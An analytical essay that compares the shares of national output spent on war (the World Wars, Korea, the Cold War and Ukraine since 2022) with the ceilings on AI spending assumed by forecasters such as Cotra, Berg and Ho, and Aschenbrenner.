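The Axis cases, like the British and Soviet ones, cast doubt on the idea that nearness to the fighting and central planning decided a country's military share. Italy's share fell as the front approached its territory. Harrison also counts Japan as weakly mobilized until 1943 despite the threat, though Japan's 43 percent that year was about the same as the American share.

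The degree of central control doesn't explain much either. Japan built a highly centralised war economy, but its military share rose late and the economy collapsed soon afterwards. Rivalries between party bosses, ministries and the army divided the German administration, yet Germany's military share had passed 50 percent by 1941.

Harrison's explanation is that a country had to keep its economy working as a whole while the war pulled it apart. Factories needed fuel, workers needed food, and farmers needed a reason to sell it. Rich countries found this easier. Poor countries could manage it if they had a large territory with its own raw materials, help from allies, or a government that could force farmers to deliver food, and the Soviet Union had all three.

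*Why the Rich Won* (Harrison, 2004) gives further reasons why food stopped reaching the towns in poorer countries, mostly in the First World War. Farmers had fewer goods to buy and had lost young men and horses to the army. Governments made the towns' shortages worse by trying to buy food cheaply to save money, and farmers responded by eating more of it or feeding it to their animals. The army got what was left first, and workers in the towns went hungry even though the country as a whole might have had enough. The British and American governments paid farmers more, and farmers increased production.

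Wealth helped Britain cope with the loss of many of its imports in the Second World War. In 1942 it was importing food at half the rate of the war's first months. But British farmers doubled the wheat crop between the late 1930s and 1943, and the average person still got about 2,800 to 2,900 calories a day, compared with 3,000 before the war. The economist Mancur Olson argued that this was possible because people in rich countries use most goods partly for nonessential purposes, which they can give up first. Such adjustments have limits. Germany had replaced much of its imported oil with synthetic fuel, but after it lost Romanian oil in August 1944 and the Allies bombed its synthetic plants, it could not find another substitute.

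Richer countries could also absorb more waste. In June 1917 the German interior minister, Karl Helfferich, complained that factories everywhere stood unfinished or idle because the army had ordered them without checking whether there was enough coal and labour. American officers made almost the same complaint in 1942. Harrison argues that this mistake added to Germany's economic decline in the First World War but did little harm to the United States.

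To test whether richer countries mobilized faster, Harrison compared each country's prewar GDP per head with how much the share of output going to the government or the military rose in the first full year of war. His data cover eight countries from the First World War and six from the Second. In his preferred estimate, a country twice as rich as another raised the share by about 19 points more. Countries an ocean away from the fighting raised it by 18 points less than their income would predict, and the Soviet Union by 32 points more. Together with an allowance for differences between the two wars, these factors account for 82 percent of the variation.

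That is a strong result, but it comes from only 14 cases and depends on treating the Soviet Union as an exception. Without that exception, Harrison finds that the effect of income is less than half as large and could be due to chance. He also finds that, across 20 countries, output grew faster during the wars in richer ones, but the richest were mostly far from the fighting, and he can't separate the effect of income from that of distance.

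His test is also about speed, and the highest shares look quite different:

| Power | GDP per head, 1938 (1990 dollars) | Rise in first full year of war (points) | Highest share (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 6,134 | 20 | 42 |
| Britain | 5,983 | 29 | 55 |
| Germany | 5,126 | 17 | about 75 |
| Italy | 3,244 | 11 | 23 |
| Japan | 2,356 | 6 | 76 |
| Soviet Union | 2,150 | 33 | 61 |

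Apart from the Soviet Union, the richer countries mobilized faster, but the two poorest countries reached higher peaks than the two richest. If Harrison is right, being rich let a country move resources quickly and keep its economy together afterwards, but didn't always lead to a higher peak. Britain and the United States had less need for a high peak because they were allies with much larger combined resources. So the low American peak is weak evidence of how much the United States could have diverted.

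### How long the highest shares lasted

Germany devoted 70 percent or more of its national output to the war for about two years, while Japan's share passed 50 percent only in 1944. German output then fell by 29 percent in 1945, and Japanese output by 24 percent. The Soviet Union stayed at 61 percent for two years and had to ease the war effort at home to keep going. Britain kept its share above 50 percent for four years without a breakdown, though with a lot of help from abroad.

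Falling output accounts for about half of the rise in the Soviet share, but for very little of the German and Japanese peaks. German output was still growing in 1944, and Japanese output had fallen by less than 3 percent since 1943. Those two peaks are inflated mainly because they include spending that other countries paid for or that took place abroad.

Harrison notes that the German economy broke down only when heavy bombing combined with invasion from east and west, so the high share alone did not bring it down. If Ono is right, Japan would probably have had to cut back even without the blockade and the bombing, but the war ended before anyone could check this. No country kept a share of 70 percent for more than about two years, and the two that reached it were losing a war and using resources they had taken from others.

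This makes it difficult to pick one wartime figure as a ceiling. Broadberry and Harrison write that the major economies devoted 50 to 70 percent of national income to the Second World War, and that this was the limit of what a modern economy could sustain at the time. But their range leaves out the United States and Italy, and it includes resources from abroad. After a rough correction for those resources, Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union each spent something like half of their own output on the war, and Japan seems to have spent about a third. These domestic shares are a better starting point for estimating the most a state could pay for AI from its own economy, though a country that depends on imports would probably fall well short of them, as Italy did.

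Harrison also doubts that the pattern applies outside the period from 1914 to 1945. Before 1914, most people were too poor for governments to take half of what they produced. After 1945, nuclear weapons let any rich country, however small, acquire devastating force for a few billion dollars, so governments that feared for their survival no longer needed to put half of national output into armies.

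## Korea, the Cold War and Ukraine: shares reached since 1945

Within five years of the end of the Second World War, American officials were using its spending share much as people now use it when discussing AI. In January 1950, five months after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, President Truman ordered a review of American strategy. A group led by Paul Nitze, head of the State Department's planning staff, wrote the resulting National Security Council report, *NSC 68*, that April. The group recommended a rapid military build-up against the Soviet Union and wrote that "our very independence as a nation may be at stake".

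### The 50 percent claim of 1950

Nitze's group had to show that the United States could afford the build-up. They wrote that in an emergency it could devote upward of 50 percent of GNP to military spending, foreign aid and investment, as it had during the Second World War. In 1949 it devoted about 22 percent: 6 to the military, 2 to aid and 14 to investment. The Soviet Union already put about 40 percent of its resources into the military and investment, and the group thought it could reach only about 50. With American output at $255 billion and Soviet output at about $65 billion, a 50 percent share would give the United States about $128 billion a year and the Soviet Union about $33 billion.

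An earlier chapter of the National Security Council's *NSC 68* gives a different version, in which the United States could put more than 50 percent into military purposes and foreign aid alone. The wartime record doesn't support this, since defence purchases, which already included Lend-Lease, peaked at 43 percent of GDP. The broader version is about right only if it covers everything except household consumption.

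American officials' estimate of the Soviet limit, made only a few years after the war, looks too low. By Harrison's figures, the Soviet Union put about 49 percent of its output into the war in 1943, even after subtracting Allied aid and without counting civilian investment. It could not have sustained that share for long, but the officials still underestimated how much a rival could divert in an emergency.

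NSC-68 also argued that the build-up need not make Americans poorer. Industrial production had fallen by 10 percent between early 1948 and late 1949, and about 4.75 million people were out of work in March 1950, compared with 670,000 in 1944. The paper said that GNP could soon reach $300 billion if the economy ran near full capacity, and that the government could pay for the build-up out of this growth. It noted that consumption had risen by about a fifth between 1939 and 1944, but the country had less slack in 1950 than at the start of the war.

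They thought the American limit was political. The United States was held back by "the decision on the proper allocation of resources", whereas the Soviet Union was already producing close to the most it could. They also discussed the view that free countries can mobilize only once they are at war, which some Americans were using to argue for attacking the Soviet Union first. They called it "a powerful argument in the light of history" but said the free world had to prove it wrong.

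Nobody proposed spending close to half of output. *NSC-68* (Nitze and Drew, 1994), which collects the documents with Nitze's recollections, explains that the policy paper contained no budget figures because Secretary of State Dean Acheson wanted to settle the policy before the cost. Nitze estimated about $40 billion a year for four or five years, three times the existing military budget. That was 16 percent of 1949 GNP, or 13 percent of the $300 billion GNP that the group hoped for. Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson had promised Truman to hold the budget to $13 billion, and Nitze recalled that senior officers found it hard to imagine more than $5 billion extra.

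The wartime share therefore served mainly to make a much smaller programme look affordable. Acheson wrote in his memoir, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, that the purpose of NSC-68 was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'". Nitze disagreed and said his staff had been writing a secret assessment for the President. The government kept the paper classified until 1975.

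### The Korean build-up

In April 1950 Truman sent the paper back and asked what its proposals would cost. Many officials opposed the likely spending until North Korea invaded South Korea in June, and Truman approved the paper's conclusions in September. After a massive Chinese counterattack in November, the Joint Chiefs of Staff brought the target date for the larger forces forward by two years, to June 1952. Truman declared a national emergency in December.

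That month Leon Keyserling, who chaired the President's Council of Economic Advisers, compared the plan with the Second World War in a memorandum that Nitze and Drew reprint:

| | Planned peak, 1952 | Second World War peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National security spending, percent of output | about 25 | about 42 |
| Armed forces, percent of labour force | about 4.5 | over 17 |
| Military use of steel, percent of supply | 15–20 | well over 50 |
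| Military use of copper, percent of supply | under 33 | 67 |
| Military use of aluminium, percent of supply | under 33 | over 80 |

Keyserling thought the plan fell about halfway between business as usual and a really large effort, and that even the large effort would be well short of all-out war. He expected output of cars and other metal consumer goods to fall by 60 percent or more, and housebuilding by more than a third. But he expected total consumption in 1952 to be within 10 percent of its 1950 level and nearly a quarter above that of 1944. He thought the country could maintain the planned forces indefinitely with longer hours and enough investment.

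He worried more about particular materials than about the total. Trying to complete the government's copper stockpile by June 1952 would have meant giving up all industrial expansion at home and disrupting the economies of allies. The United States could run out of a material it needed even if it could afford the plan as a share of output.

Spending never reached 25 percent. Federal defence outlays rose from about 5 percent of GDP in fiscal 1950 to 7 percent in fiscal 1951 and peaked at about 14 percent in fiscal 1953. Keyserling's 25 percent was a broader total that included foreign aid, stockpiles and civil defence. The cost table for the same plan lists these and some smaller programmes at about $13 billion in fiscal 1952, or roughly 4 percent of output, so they explain less than half of the gap between 14 and 25 percent. Equipment deliveries also ran late, and Truman stretched the programme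 over more years.

Published budgets give a higher figure than outlays do. A reference article, *NSC 68*, puts the 1951 defence budget at $60 billion, more than 18 percent of GNP, and Drew gives $48.2 billion. The government approved these sums but spent much of the money in later years, as factories delivered the goods, so a large approved share can come long before the economy diverts that much.

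Congress was fairly willing to raise taxes, and it increased income and corporate taxes and brought back the excess profits tax. The federal budget was in surplus in fiscal 1951, and the deficits of the next two years were below 2 percent of GDP, although Nitze later complained that the administration had relied heavily on deficits. Keyserling had warned of a deficit running at over $30 billion a year by early 1952, about a tenth of output.

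The Korean War raised the American military share by about 9 points in three years, compared with 31 points between 1941 and 1943. The peak was close to the 12 percent reached in 1941, before Pearl Harbor, because of fear of Germany and Japan. These are the two occasions when Americans came to see a rival as a threat to the country without an attack on their own territory, and both times the share reached between 12 and 14 percent. But Pearl Harbor interrupted the first build-up, and in the second the government stopped well short of what its own economists thought possible.

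### Eisenhower and the long decline

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953 and cut the defence budget that Truman had proposed. Nitze's group had warned that by 1954 the Soviet Union might have enough atomic bombs to devastate the United States. Eisenhower refused to plan around a single year of danger because he expected the rivalry to last for decades. He thought that spending more on the military than the economy could comfortably support would damage what the spending was supposed to protect. He also feared that the permanent controls and heavy taxes needed for very high spending would turn the country into a garrison state. In a speech in April 1953 he said that one modern heavy bomber cost as much as a modern school in each of more than 30 cities.

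Eisenhower could cut spending because nuclear weapons were a cheaper way to deter an attack. His government relied more on them, and the army shrank by about a third between 1953 and 1957. The fall in the American share after 1953 is weak evidence of the most that taxpayers would have accepted, because the government needed less money.

US defence outlays fell to about 9 percent of GDP by 1960 and were about 9 percent in 1968, at the height of the Vietnam War. They dropped below 5 percent in the late 1970s, rose to about 6 percent in the mid-1980s and were about 3 percent by the end of the 1990s. Because the economy had grown so much, real spending in the mid-1980s was about the same as at the Korean peak, but took less than half the share of GDP.

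### The Soviet burden

The Soviet government kept a high share for much longer than the United States, but estimates of its size differ by more than a factor of two. Nitze's group put the military's share of Soviet resources (GNP plus reparations) at 13.8 percent in 1949. Until 1976 the CIA thought that defence took 6 to 8 percent of Soviet GNP. It then raised its estimate to 11 to 13 percent, and by the 1980s to 15 to 17 percent. The Soviet government published a defence budget of about 20 billion roubles a year, or 2 to 3 percent of output, until Mikhail Gorbachev announced in 1989 that the real figure was 77 billion, or about 9 percent. Some Soviet economists believed that the true share was 20 to 25 percent.

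The CIA doubled its estimate of Soviet military spending in 1976 because it learned that Soviet weapons cost about twice as many roubles as it had assumed, not because it had found more weapons. Its analysts had counted tanks and missiles, estimated what each would cost and converted the total into roubles. Harrison had similar trouble with Soviet prices in the wartime figures.

Disputes over how to measure Soviet military spending and output widen the range further. The published budget left out most weapons research and procurement. Arms factories got materials at low official prices, so their accounts understated the value of what they used. If the CIA overestimated the size of the Soviet economy, as many economists later concluded, the same military spending was a larger share of it.

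Soviet military spending in the later decades of the Cold War seems to have been around 15 percent of output, although that estimate could be wrong by 5 points or more in either direction. This is about the American share at the peak of the Korean War, but the Soviet government sustained it for many years in peacetime, without needing voters' consent. Soviet economic growth became very slow over the same period. Economists disagree about how much of the slowdown came from military spending, because central planning was also failing in civilian industry and farming. Even a government that could coerce its people apparently spent no more than about a quarter of output on a rivalry without invasion, and probably much less.

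### Ukraine since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the best recent test of a very high share. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that compiles military spending by country, gives these figures for 2025:

| Country | Military spending ($ billion) | Percent of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine | 84.1 | 40 |
| Israel | 48.3 | 7.8 |
| Russia | 190 | 7.5 |
| Poland | 46.8 | 4.5 |
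| United States | 954 | 3.1 |
| South Korea | 47.8 | 2.6 |
| Taiwan | 18.2 | 2.1 |
| China | 336 | 1.7 |

The figures for Ukraine, Russia and China are estimates. Ukraine's share was the highest in the world for the fourth year in a row, though SIPRI has no figures for North Korea. Algeria was second, at 8.8 percent.

Ukraine's military spending was 3.7 percent of GDP in 2016 and about 34 percent in 2022, the first year of the full-scale war. A rise of about 30 points in a year is close to the Soviet rise after the German invasion. As in the Soviet case, part of the rise came from lost output, because Ukraine's GDP fell by more than a quarter in 2022. The economy was still roughly a fifth smaller in 2025 than before the full-scale war. At prewar output, the same spending would have been about 32 percent of GDP.

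Foreign governments financed much of Ukraine's spending. In 2025 Ukraine's partners provided $52.2 billion to support its state budget, equal to about a quarter of its GDP. This was 11 percent more than in 2024, even though the United States made no new commitments. The largest part, $37.9 billion, came as loans from the Group of Seven, which plans to recover the money from interest on frozen Russian assets. Military spending was 63 percent of all government spending, which left about $49 billion for everything else. Foreign money could therefore have covered all civilian spending, while taxes and domestic borrowing paid for the war.

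Subtracting foreign support from military spending, as Harrison did for Britain, gives the share of GDP that Ukraine financed itself. If Ukraine spent all the support within the year, this share was about 15 percent, close to the American share at the peak of the Korean War. If some of the money went into reserves, it was higher. The war used resources worth more than 40 percent of GDP, including financial military aid, which SIPRI counts as the donor's spending, and weapons from donors' stocks, whose value SIPRI leaves out.

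Ukraine also seems to have had more capacity to make weapons than money to buy them. In June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky told a defence industry forum in The Hague that Ukrainian firms could produce more than $35 billion worth of arms a year, but that about 40 percent of this capacity had no funding. He was asking allies for money and had reason to overstate the gap, but the claim is plausible because Ukraine's firms had expanded quickly by making drones, which are cheap and don't need large specialised factories. The government revised its 2025 budget twice to add $17.7 billion for the military, partly for arms production. At that point Ukraine's spending was limited more by its budget and donors than by its factories, the opposite of the situation at Mitsubishi's aircraft works in 1944.

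Ukraine has kept military spending at about a third of GDP or more since 2022, and its economy grew again in 2023 and 2024. A modern economy can therefore keep working at such a share when richer countries cover a large part of the cost. The political conditions were also unusual, because an enemy army was on Ukrainian territory and the government ruled under martial law, which postponed elections and kept most men of fighting age from leaving the country.

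### Countries that faced danger without invasion

Russia spent more than twice as much as Ukraine in dollars, but its share of GDP was less than a fifth of Ukraine's because its economy was about twelve times as large. Its government had also chosen the war and could decide how much to put into it. Military spending still took 20 percent of the Russian government's budget, the highest figure SIPRI has recorded for the country. That spending grew by 5.9 percent in 2025, the slowest rate since the full-scale invasion began. The true share is hard to check because about 79 percent of the national defence budget was classified. Sanctions have forced Russia to buy components through other countries at higher prices, so part of the increase in spending has gone to those prices rather than to more weapons.

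Israel's share was also much lower than Ukraine's, at 7.8 percent of GDP, although it fought in Gaza, Lebanon, Syria and Iran in the same year. Its spending was 97 percent higher in 2025 than in 2022, the year before the war in Gaza began. Including the $3.8 billion it received in American military aid, which SIPRI counts as American spending, would raise the share to about 8.4 percent. The share reached around 30 percent in the mid-1970s, after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, and American aid paid for much of the imported equipment. The Israeli record suggests that a democracy under attack can divert far more of its GDP to defense than it does in a war it is confident of winning.

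Taiwan is harder to reconcile with the claim about AI. China claims the island and rehearses military operations around it, so Taiwan has better reason than most countries to fear for its independence. Yet it spent only 2.1 percent of GDP on its military in 2025, even after its largest annual increase since at least 1988. The government has promised to reach 5 percent by 2030, and President Trump has asked for 10. Taiwan may be counting on American protection, and its voters may think war unlikely, but a government in an AI race could also rely on allies and have voters who doubt the danger.

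European governments have raised military spending faster since 2022 without asking much of voters. Germany exempted military spending above 1 percent of GDP from its constitutional limit on borrowing, and Britain cut foreign aid to fund its increase. NATO members agreed in June 2025 to spend 5 percent of GDP by 2035, of which 1.5 points can go to loosely defined "defence- and security-related spending". SIPRI warns that this invites creative accounting and cites reports that Italy tried to count a bridge to Sicily. Governments could also count AI data centres as defence-related and report a high share without diverting any new resources.

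These shares reflect what governments thought they needed as well as what they could raise. The Cold War rivals had nuclear weapons, and Taiwan has American backing, so they may have seen little point in spending more. If an AI race offered no cheap substitute for computing power, governments might spend a larger share of output than Eisenhower did. The Korean build-up is still the largest by the United States since 1945. A similar rise today, of 9 percentage points of GDP, would be about $3 trillion a year, around four times what the four big technology companies plan to invest in 2026.

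## Spending ceilings used by AI forecasters

AI forecasters need to assume some limit on spending, because AI budgets have grown much faster than the economy and cannot keep doing so for long. Most have taken their limit from the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. A few writers have compared AI spending with military spending in the Second World War, but as of 2026, estimates that multiply the share of GDP spent on the military in wartime by today's GDP still seem to be rare.

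### Cotra's 1 percent

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, wrote a report forecasting when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system, and then when a developer could afford it. The date depended on how fast chips got cheaper, how fast algorithms improved and how much anyone would spend on a single training run.

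Ajeya Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double about every two years, reaching roughly $100 billion in 2040. She based the 2040 figure on the finances of the biggest technology companies. Each held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash and was worth around ten times as much on the stock market, and she guessed that one of them could borrow 10 to 50 percent of its value for a project this promising.

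Cotra also set a long-run limit on spending, which according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, was 1 percent of the GDP of the largest country. Her reason, which Hadshar quotes in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, was that the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7 percent of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and Apollo about 3.6 percent over its four peak years. One percent of current American GDP is $330 billion. In Cotra's projection, spending would not reach the ceiling until the mid-2040s at the earliest. She released the report as a draft and warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that its numbers were "very much in flux".

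The ceiling allows more total spending than it appears to, because it applies to one training run while the historical figures cover whole projects. Cotra thought that a whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, might cost 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for the final run. If that run reached the ceiling, the project would cost between 2 and 10 percent of a year's GDP, a range from about the cost of the Manhattan Project to nearly three times that of Apollo.

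She also priced compute at its rental cost. If a run lasts 100 days and chips last four years, the run uses up about 7 percent of the chips' working life. A run with a rental cost of $330 billion could therefore need chips and data centres worth well over $3 trillion, about a tenth of GDP. Someone would have to pay for them up front, though the owner could use them for other work afterwards.

One objection to Cotra's ceiling is that a government unwilling to lose would exceed it. The Manhattan Project was not short of money, so its cost shows what building a bomb took and is weak evidence of what Roosevelt would have paid. The United States was spending about 40 times Cotra's percentage on the war as a whole. Her ceiling is a reasonable guess for a project that a government badly wants but doesn't think it needs to survive.

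A government could also buy more with each dollar. Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips, charges far more than its chips cost to make, and a state could force it to sell closer to cost. One reader of Cotra's report estimated that Nvidia could have sold its H100 chip, then priced at about $33,000, for $1,500 without losing money. That looks too optimistic, because the chip also needs scarce memory and packaging. Even so, a state that pushes down the price of what it buys spends a smaller share of GDP on the same quantity, a problem Harrison also faced with Soviet tanks.

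No known training run has come near 1 percent of GDP, so the ceiling is untested. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, Cotra's forecasts of spending growth and chip prices were close, but she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, and they have improved by about 200 percent, a tripling every year. At that pace, four years of better algorithms are equivalent to an 81-fold increase in compute. To get the same increase through spending alone, at unchanged chip prices, a country would need to go from 0.5 to 40 percent of GDP.

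### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) and 89 experts on catastrophic risks. Participants forecast how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The median superforecaster said $35 million for 2024. Hadshar calculates that the superforecasters' answers imply a doubling every 8.4 years until 2050, which would put the largest run in 2050 at about $300 million. Cotra expected spending to pass that level before 2025.

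Most of the low forecasts were current costs multiplied by a modest factor. Training costs seemed to have stayed at around $10 million for several years, technology companies were cutting budgets, and some forecasters thought that AI developers were running out of text to train on. One team suspected that costs had grown earlier because researchers were showing off. The higher forecasts, like Cotra's, were based on what companies and governments could afford. A few forecasters mentioned a public effort on the scale of the atomic bomb project or a contest between the United States and China, and one thought that AI might speed up economic growth so much that the ceiling on spending would disappear.

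The forecast for 2024 was already too low when the tournament closed. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes in the *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* chapter of *Situational Awareness* that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and that people often put the rental cost of the chips at about $100 million. That is almost three times the forecast. The forecasters could not have known, since OpenAI had not yet announced the model. Cotra's figure looked too high for a while. In 2022 she thought a $1 billion run by 2025 had become a little less likely, and in 2023 her forecast was still more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate of the most expensive run to date.

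When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The biggest single reason was the slower growth they forecast in spending.

### Programmes the size of the Manhattan Project

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, asked when a government might start a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every mental task. They estimated that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost 0.4 percent of GDP at their peak, equivalent to about $80 billion a year when they wrote. ITER, the international fusion reactor, was then costing just under $2 billion a year, and the F-35 fighter about $16 billion. They judged that a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo would be effectively beyond the means of the private sector.

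At present output, 0.4 percent of US GDP is $132 billion. Levin and Maas expected only a few of the richest states to be capable of such spending. About five years later, Meta alone plans to invest slightly more than that in 2026, though not all of it is for AI.

Levin and Maas argue that money helps only when researchers know what to spend it on. In 1932, they say, the American government could have put 4 or even 40 percent of GDP into the military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Too much of the basic science was missing, and nobody could yet break the problem into parts that separate teams could work on at once. By 1942, researchers could divide the work this way. If Levin and Maas are right, spending a wartime share of GDP might be useless in one decade and decisive in the next.

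Some AI forecasters thought AI research was probably not ready in 2020. Part of their evidence was that no AI laboratory received even a few billion dollars a year, although several technology companies could easily have provided it. They reasoned that a convincing plan for AGI would have attracted far more. Companies now invest hundreds of billions, so by this test the field has advanced a long way. The test is imperfect, though, because companies can also profit from AI without reaching AGI.

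In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended above all that Congress fund an effort like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* lists two specific requests: authority and funding for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, which makes suppliers fill the government's orders first. Neither request names a sum. The article describes the passage as reading like an insertion into the report, so it may not reflect much work by the commission. A priority rating would also not limit how much the government ordered, which was the problem with such ratings in 1942.

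Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated what such a programme could buy. They assumed that the government would start it, pool private companies' compute and invest the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. That share was 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project, or $122 billion a year, and 0.8 percent for Apollo, or $244 billion. Their Apollo share is twice the one Levin and Maas used because it covers NASA's whole budget. Cotra probably used the same broad measure, since 3.6 percent over four years averages 0.9 percent a year.

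They assumed that the government would spend the larger sum in each of three years. They measured compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that a chip performs. Their calculation was

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The 0.8 is the share of the budget spent on hardware. The bracket allows for chips that do 30 percent more work per dollar each year, so three years of spending buy about four times as much as the first year. That gives the project the equivalent of about $780 billion of hardware at first-year prices. An H100 performs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second for each dollar of its price, and a 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds. The 0.4 means the chips run at 40 percent of their top speed. The final 2 is there because chips can do twice as many operations when they store numbers less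 precisely.

Berg and Ho checked this result by projecting Nvidia's revenue, taking the American share and assuming that the government pooled the chips. This gave hardware worth about $230 billion a year on average, or the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹, lies between the two estimates. It is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used for the largest model at the time. They thought the industry would otherwise need until the end of the decade to reach this scale, so the programme would save about two years. They also estimated that the run would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City's average use, and judged that the government could obtain it.

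The second calculation reaches nearly the same budget as the Apollo share without any new public money. By 2027 the companies would be buying that much hardware anyway, so most of the gain comes from using the chips for one training run. If the government bought chips beyond what the companies wanted, prices would rise, an effect Berg and Ho say they left out. They also assumed ample political support, so they treated two of the three limits, the political limit and most of the supply limit, as already solved. They warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chips, and that developers usually need time for smaller trial runs before a very large one.

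Private investment has since reached that scale without a national project. The four big American companies plan to invest roughly three times the Apollo share in 2026. But they compete with each other and use many of their chips to serve customers, so no single training run gets close to the compute that Berg and Ho imagined.

### Aschenbrenner's $8 trillion

Aschenbrenner's essay, published in June 2024, has much larger numbers. He started from the computing cluster that trained GPT-4, which he thought had cost about $500 million to build, and extended the growth in training compute, about a tenfold increase every two years. On that trend the largest cluster would cost more than $1 trillion by 2030. He assumed that total AI investment would grow more slowly, doubling each year:

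| Year | World AI investment a year | Share of American electricity output it would need (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | about $150 billion | 1–2 |
| 2026 | about $500 billion | 5 |
| 2028 | about $2 trillion | 20 |
| 2030 | about $8 trillion | 100 |

If the United States paid the whole $8 trillion, it would spend 24 percent of its present GDP, about twice the share it spent on defence in 1941. Aschenbrenner extrapolated the $8 trillion from a trend, without basing it on wartime spending. He used historical precedents to defend a smaller figure, $1 trillion a year by 2027, or about 3 percent of American GDP. One precedent was government borrowing in the Second World War, which exceeded 100 percent of GDP in Britain and Japan and 60 percent in the United States.

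Unlike the military share, which covers a single year, Aschenbrenner's wartime borrowing figures divide several years of loans by one year's output, so they can pass 100 percent while the economy is still feeding its population. They also leave out everything that taxes paid for, so a government that taxed more heavily would have a lower figure for the same war. Tassava's total for American borrowing is about 75 percent of 1944 GDP, well above the military share in any single year.

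Spreading each total over the years it covers gives a rough annual figure:

| Precedent | Total, percent of one year's GDP | Years | Average per year (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British railway investment, 1841–50 | about 40 | 10 | 4 |
| American borrowing, Second World War | over 60 | 5 | over 12 |
| British borrowing, Second World War | over 100 | 6 | over 16 |

The railway figure is close to the wartime American share, but it is a total over several years and averages only a tenth of that share per year. Aschenbrenner also notes that China has invested more than 40 percent of its GDP each year for two decades, but this covers all investment in the country, including housing, roads and factories. His precedents support spending of $1 trillion a year. They lend less support to $8 trillion a year, because the American wartime borrowing he cites, scaled to 2024 GDP, is $17 trillion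 over about five years, or roughly $3.4 trillion a year.

Aschenbrenner's figure of $500 billion for worldwide AI investment in 2026 has turned out to be roughly right and probably too low. The four big American companies alone plan to invest roughly $730 billion this year. Some of that goes on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, but the rest would fall below $500 billion only if more than 30 percent were unrelated. The United States is also on course to reach his figure of $1 trillion in 2027 if Fitzgerald's forecast is right.

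Spending would have to rise by about 80 percent a year for four years to get from this year's total to $8 trillion in 2030. The four companies' capex is already growing that fast, so the pace is not absurd, but they have little cash left over to sustain it. The later years of the table would need outside money on a scale that only governments or the whole bond market could supply, and as much electricity as the United States now generates. Aschenbrenner thought it might take a national consortium to build the largest cluster.

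### AI as a war economy

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) makes a looser comparison between war spending and large building plans such as Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre programme that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025. According to the paper, the combined commitments come to the high hundreds of billions of dollars over five years, which is more than Manhattan or Apollo cost after inflation and approaches a major mid-twentieth-century rearmament. That may be true in dollars, but as a share of output the commitments are far smaller than such a rearmament. Spending $900 billion over five years would take about 0.5 percent of present American GDP a year, while the Korean War raised the military share of American GDP by 9 percentage points.

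In *World War AI*, an essay on the financial site Epsilon Theory, Ben Hunt (2025) compares AI spending with wartime spending as a warning. He calculates that the Second World War cost the United States about $4 trillion in today's money over roughly four years, and that companies plan to spend $4 trillion to $5 trillion on AI in the country over the next four. He puts the war at 37 percent of GDP in 1943 and the AI plans at "only" about 15 percent.

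Hunt's 15 percent is four years of AI spending divided by one year's GDP, so it is not directly comparable to an annual wartime share. The same calculation for the war, $296 billion over the 1943 GDP of $203 billion, gives about 146 percent. The AI plans come to 3 to 4 percent of GDP per year. By either measure, AI would take about a tenth as much of the economy as the war did.

Hunt's main argument does not depend on the exact size, however. He thinks the build-out will squeeze households' access to capital and energy, as the war did to civilians. Money that investors put into data centres is not available for small firms, mortgages or consumer loans, an effect economists call crowding out. Hunt points to a New York Fed survey in which lenders were rejecting credit applications at the highest rate in about twelve years and turning down more than 45 percent of requests to refinance a mortgage.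 He also extends JPMorgan forecasts and finds that data centres could use 22 to 25 percent of American electricity in 2030, up from 4.4 percent in 2023. He thinks the country could not build power plants fast enough, so prices would rise first and rationing would follow.

The credit figures are weak evidence for this. Lenders also refuse applications because of high interest rates and existing household debt, and Hunt doesn't try to separate these causes from AI. He also describes the war as harsher than the official accounts do, which show household consumption holding up. The electricity argument is stronger, because households and data centres can compete for power from the same plant.

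Hunt expects AI to create no net new jobs, whereas war production created jobs that helped make the burden of wartime spending acceptable. He thinks the purpose of AI spending is to replace workers. His forecast could be wrong, but an AI build-out hires far fewer people per dollar than an army does. A government that raised AI spending to a wartime share would therefore have less to offer the public in return for its consent.

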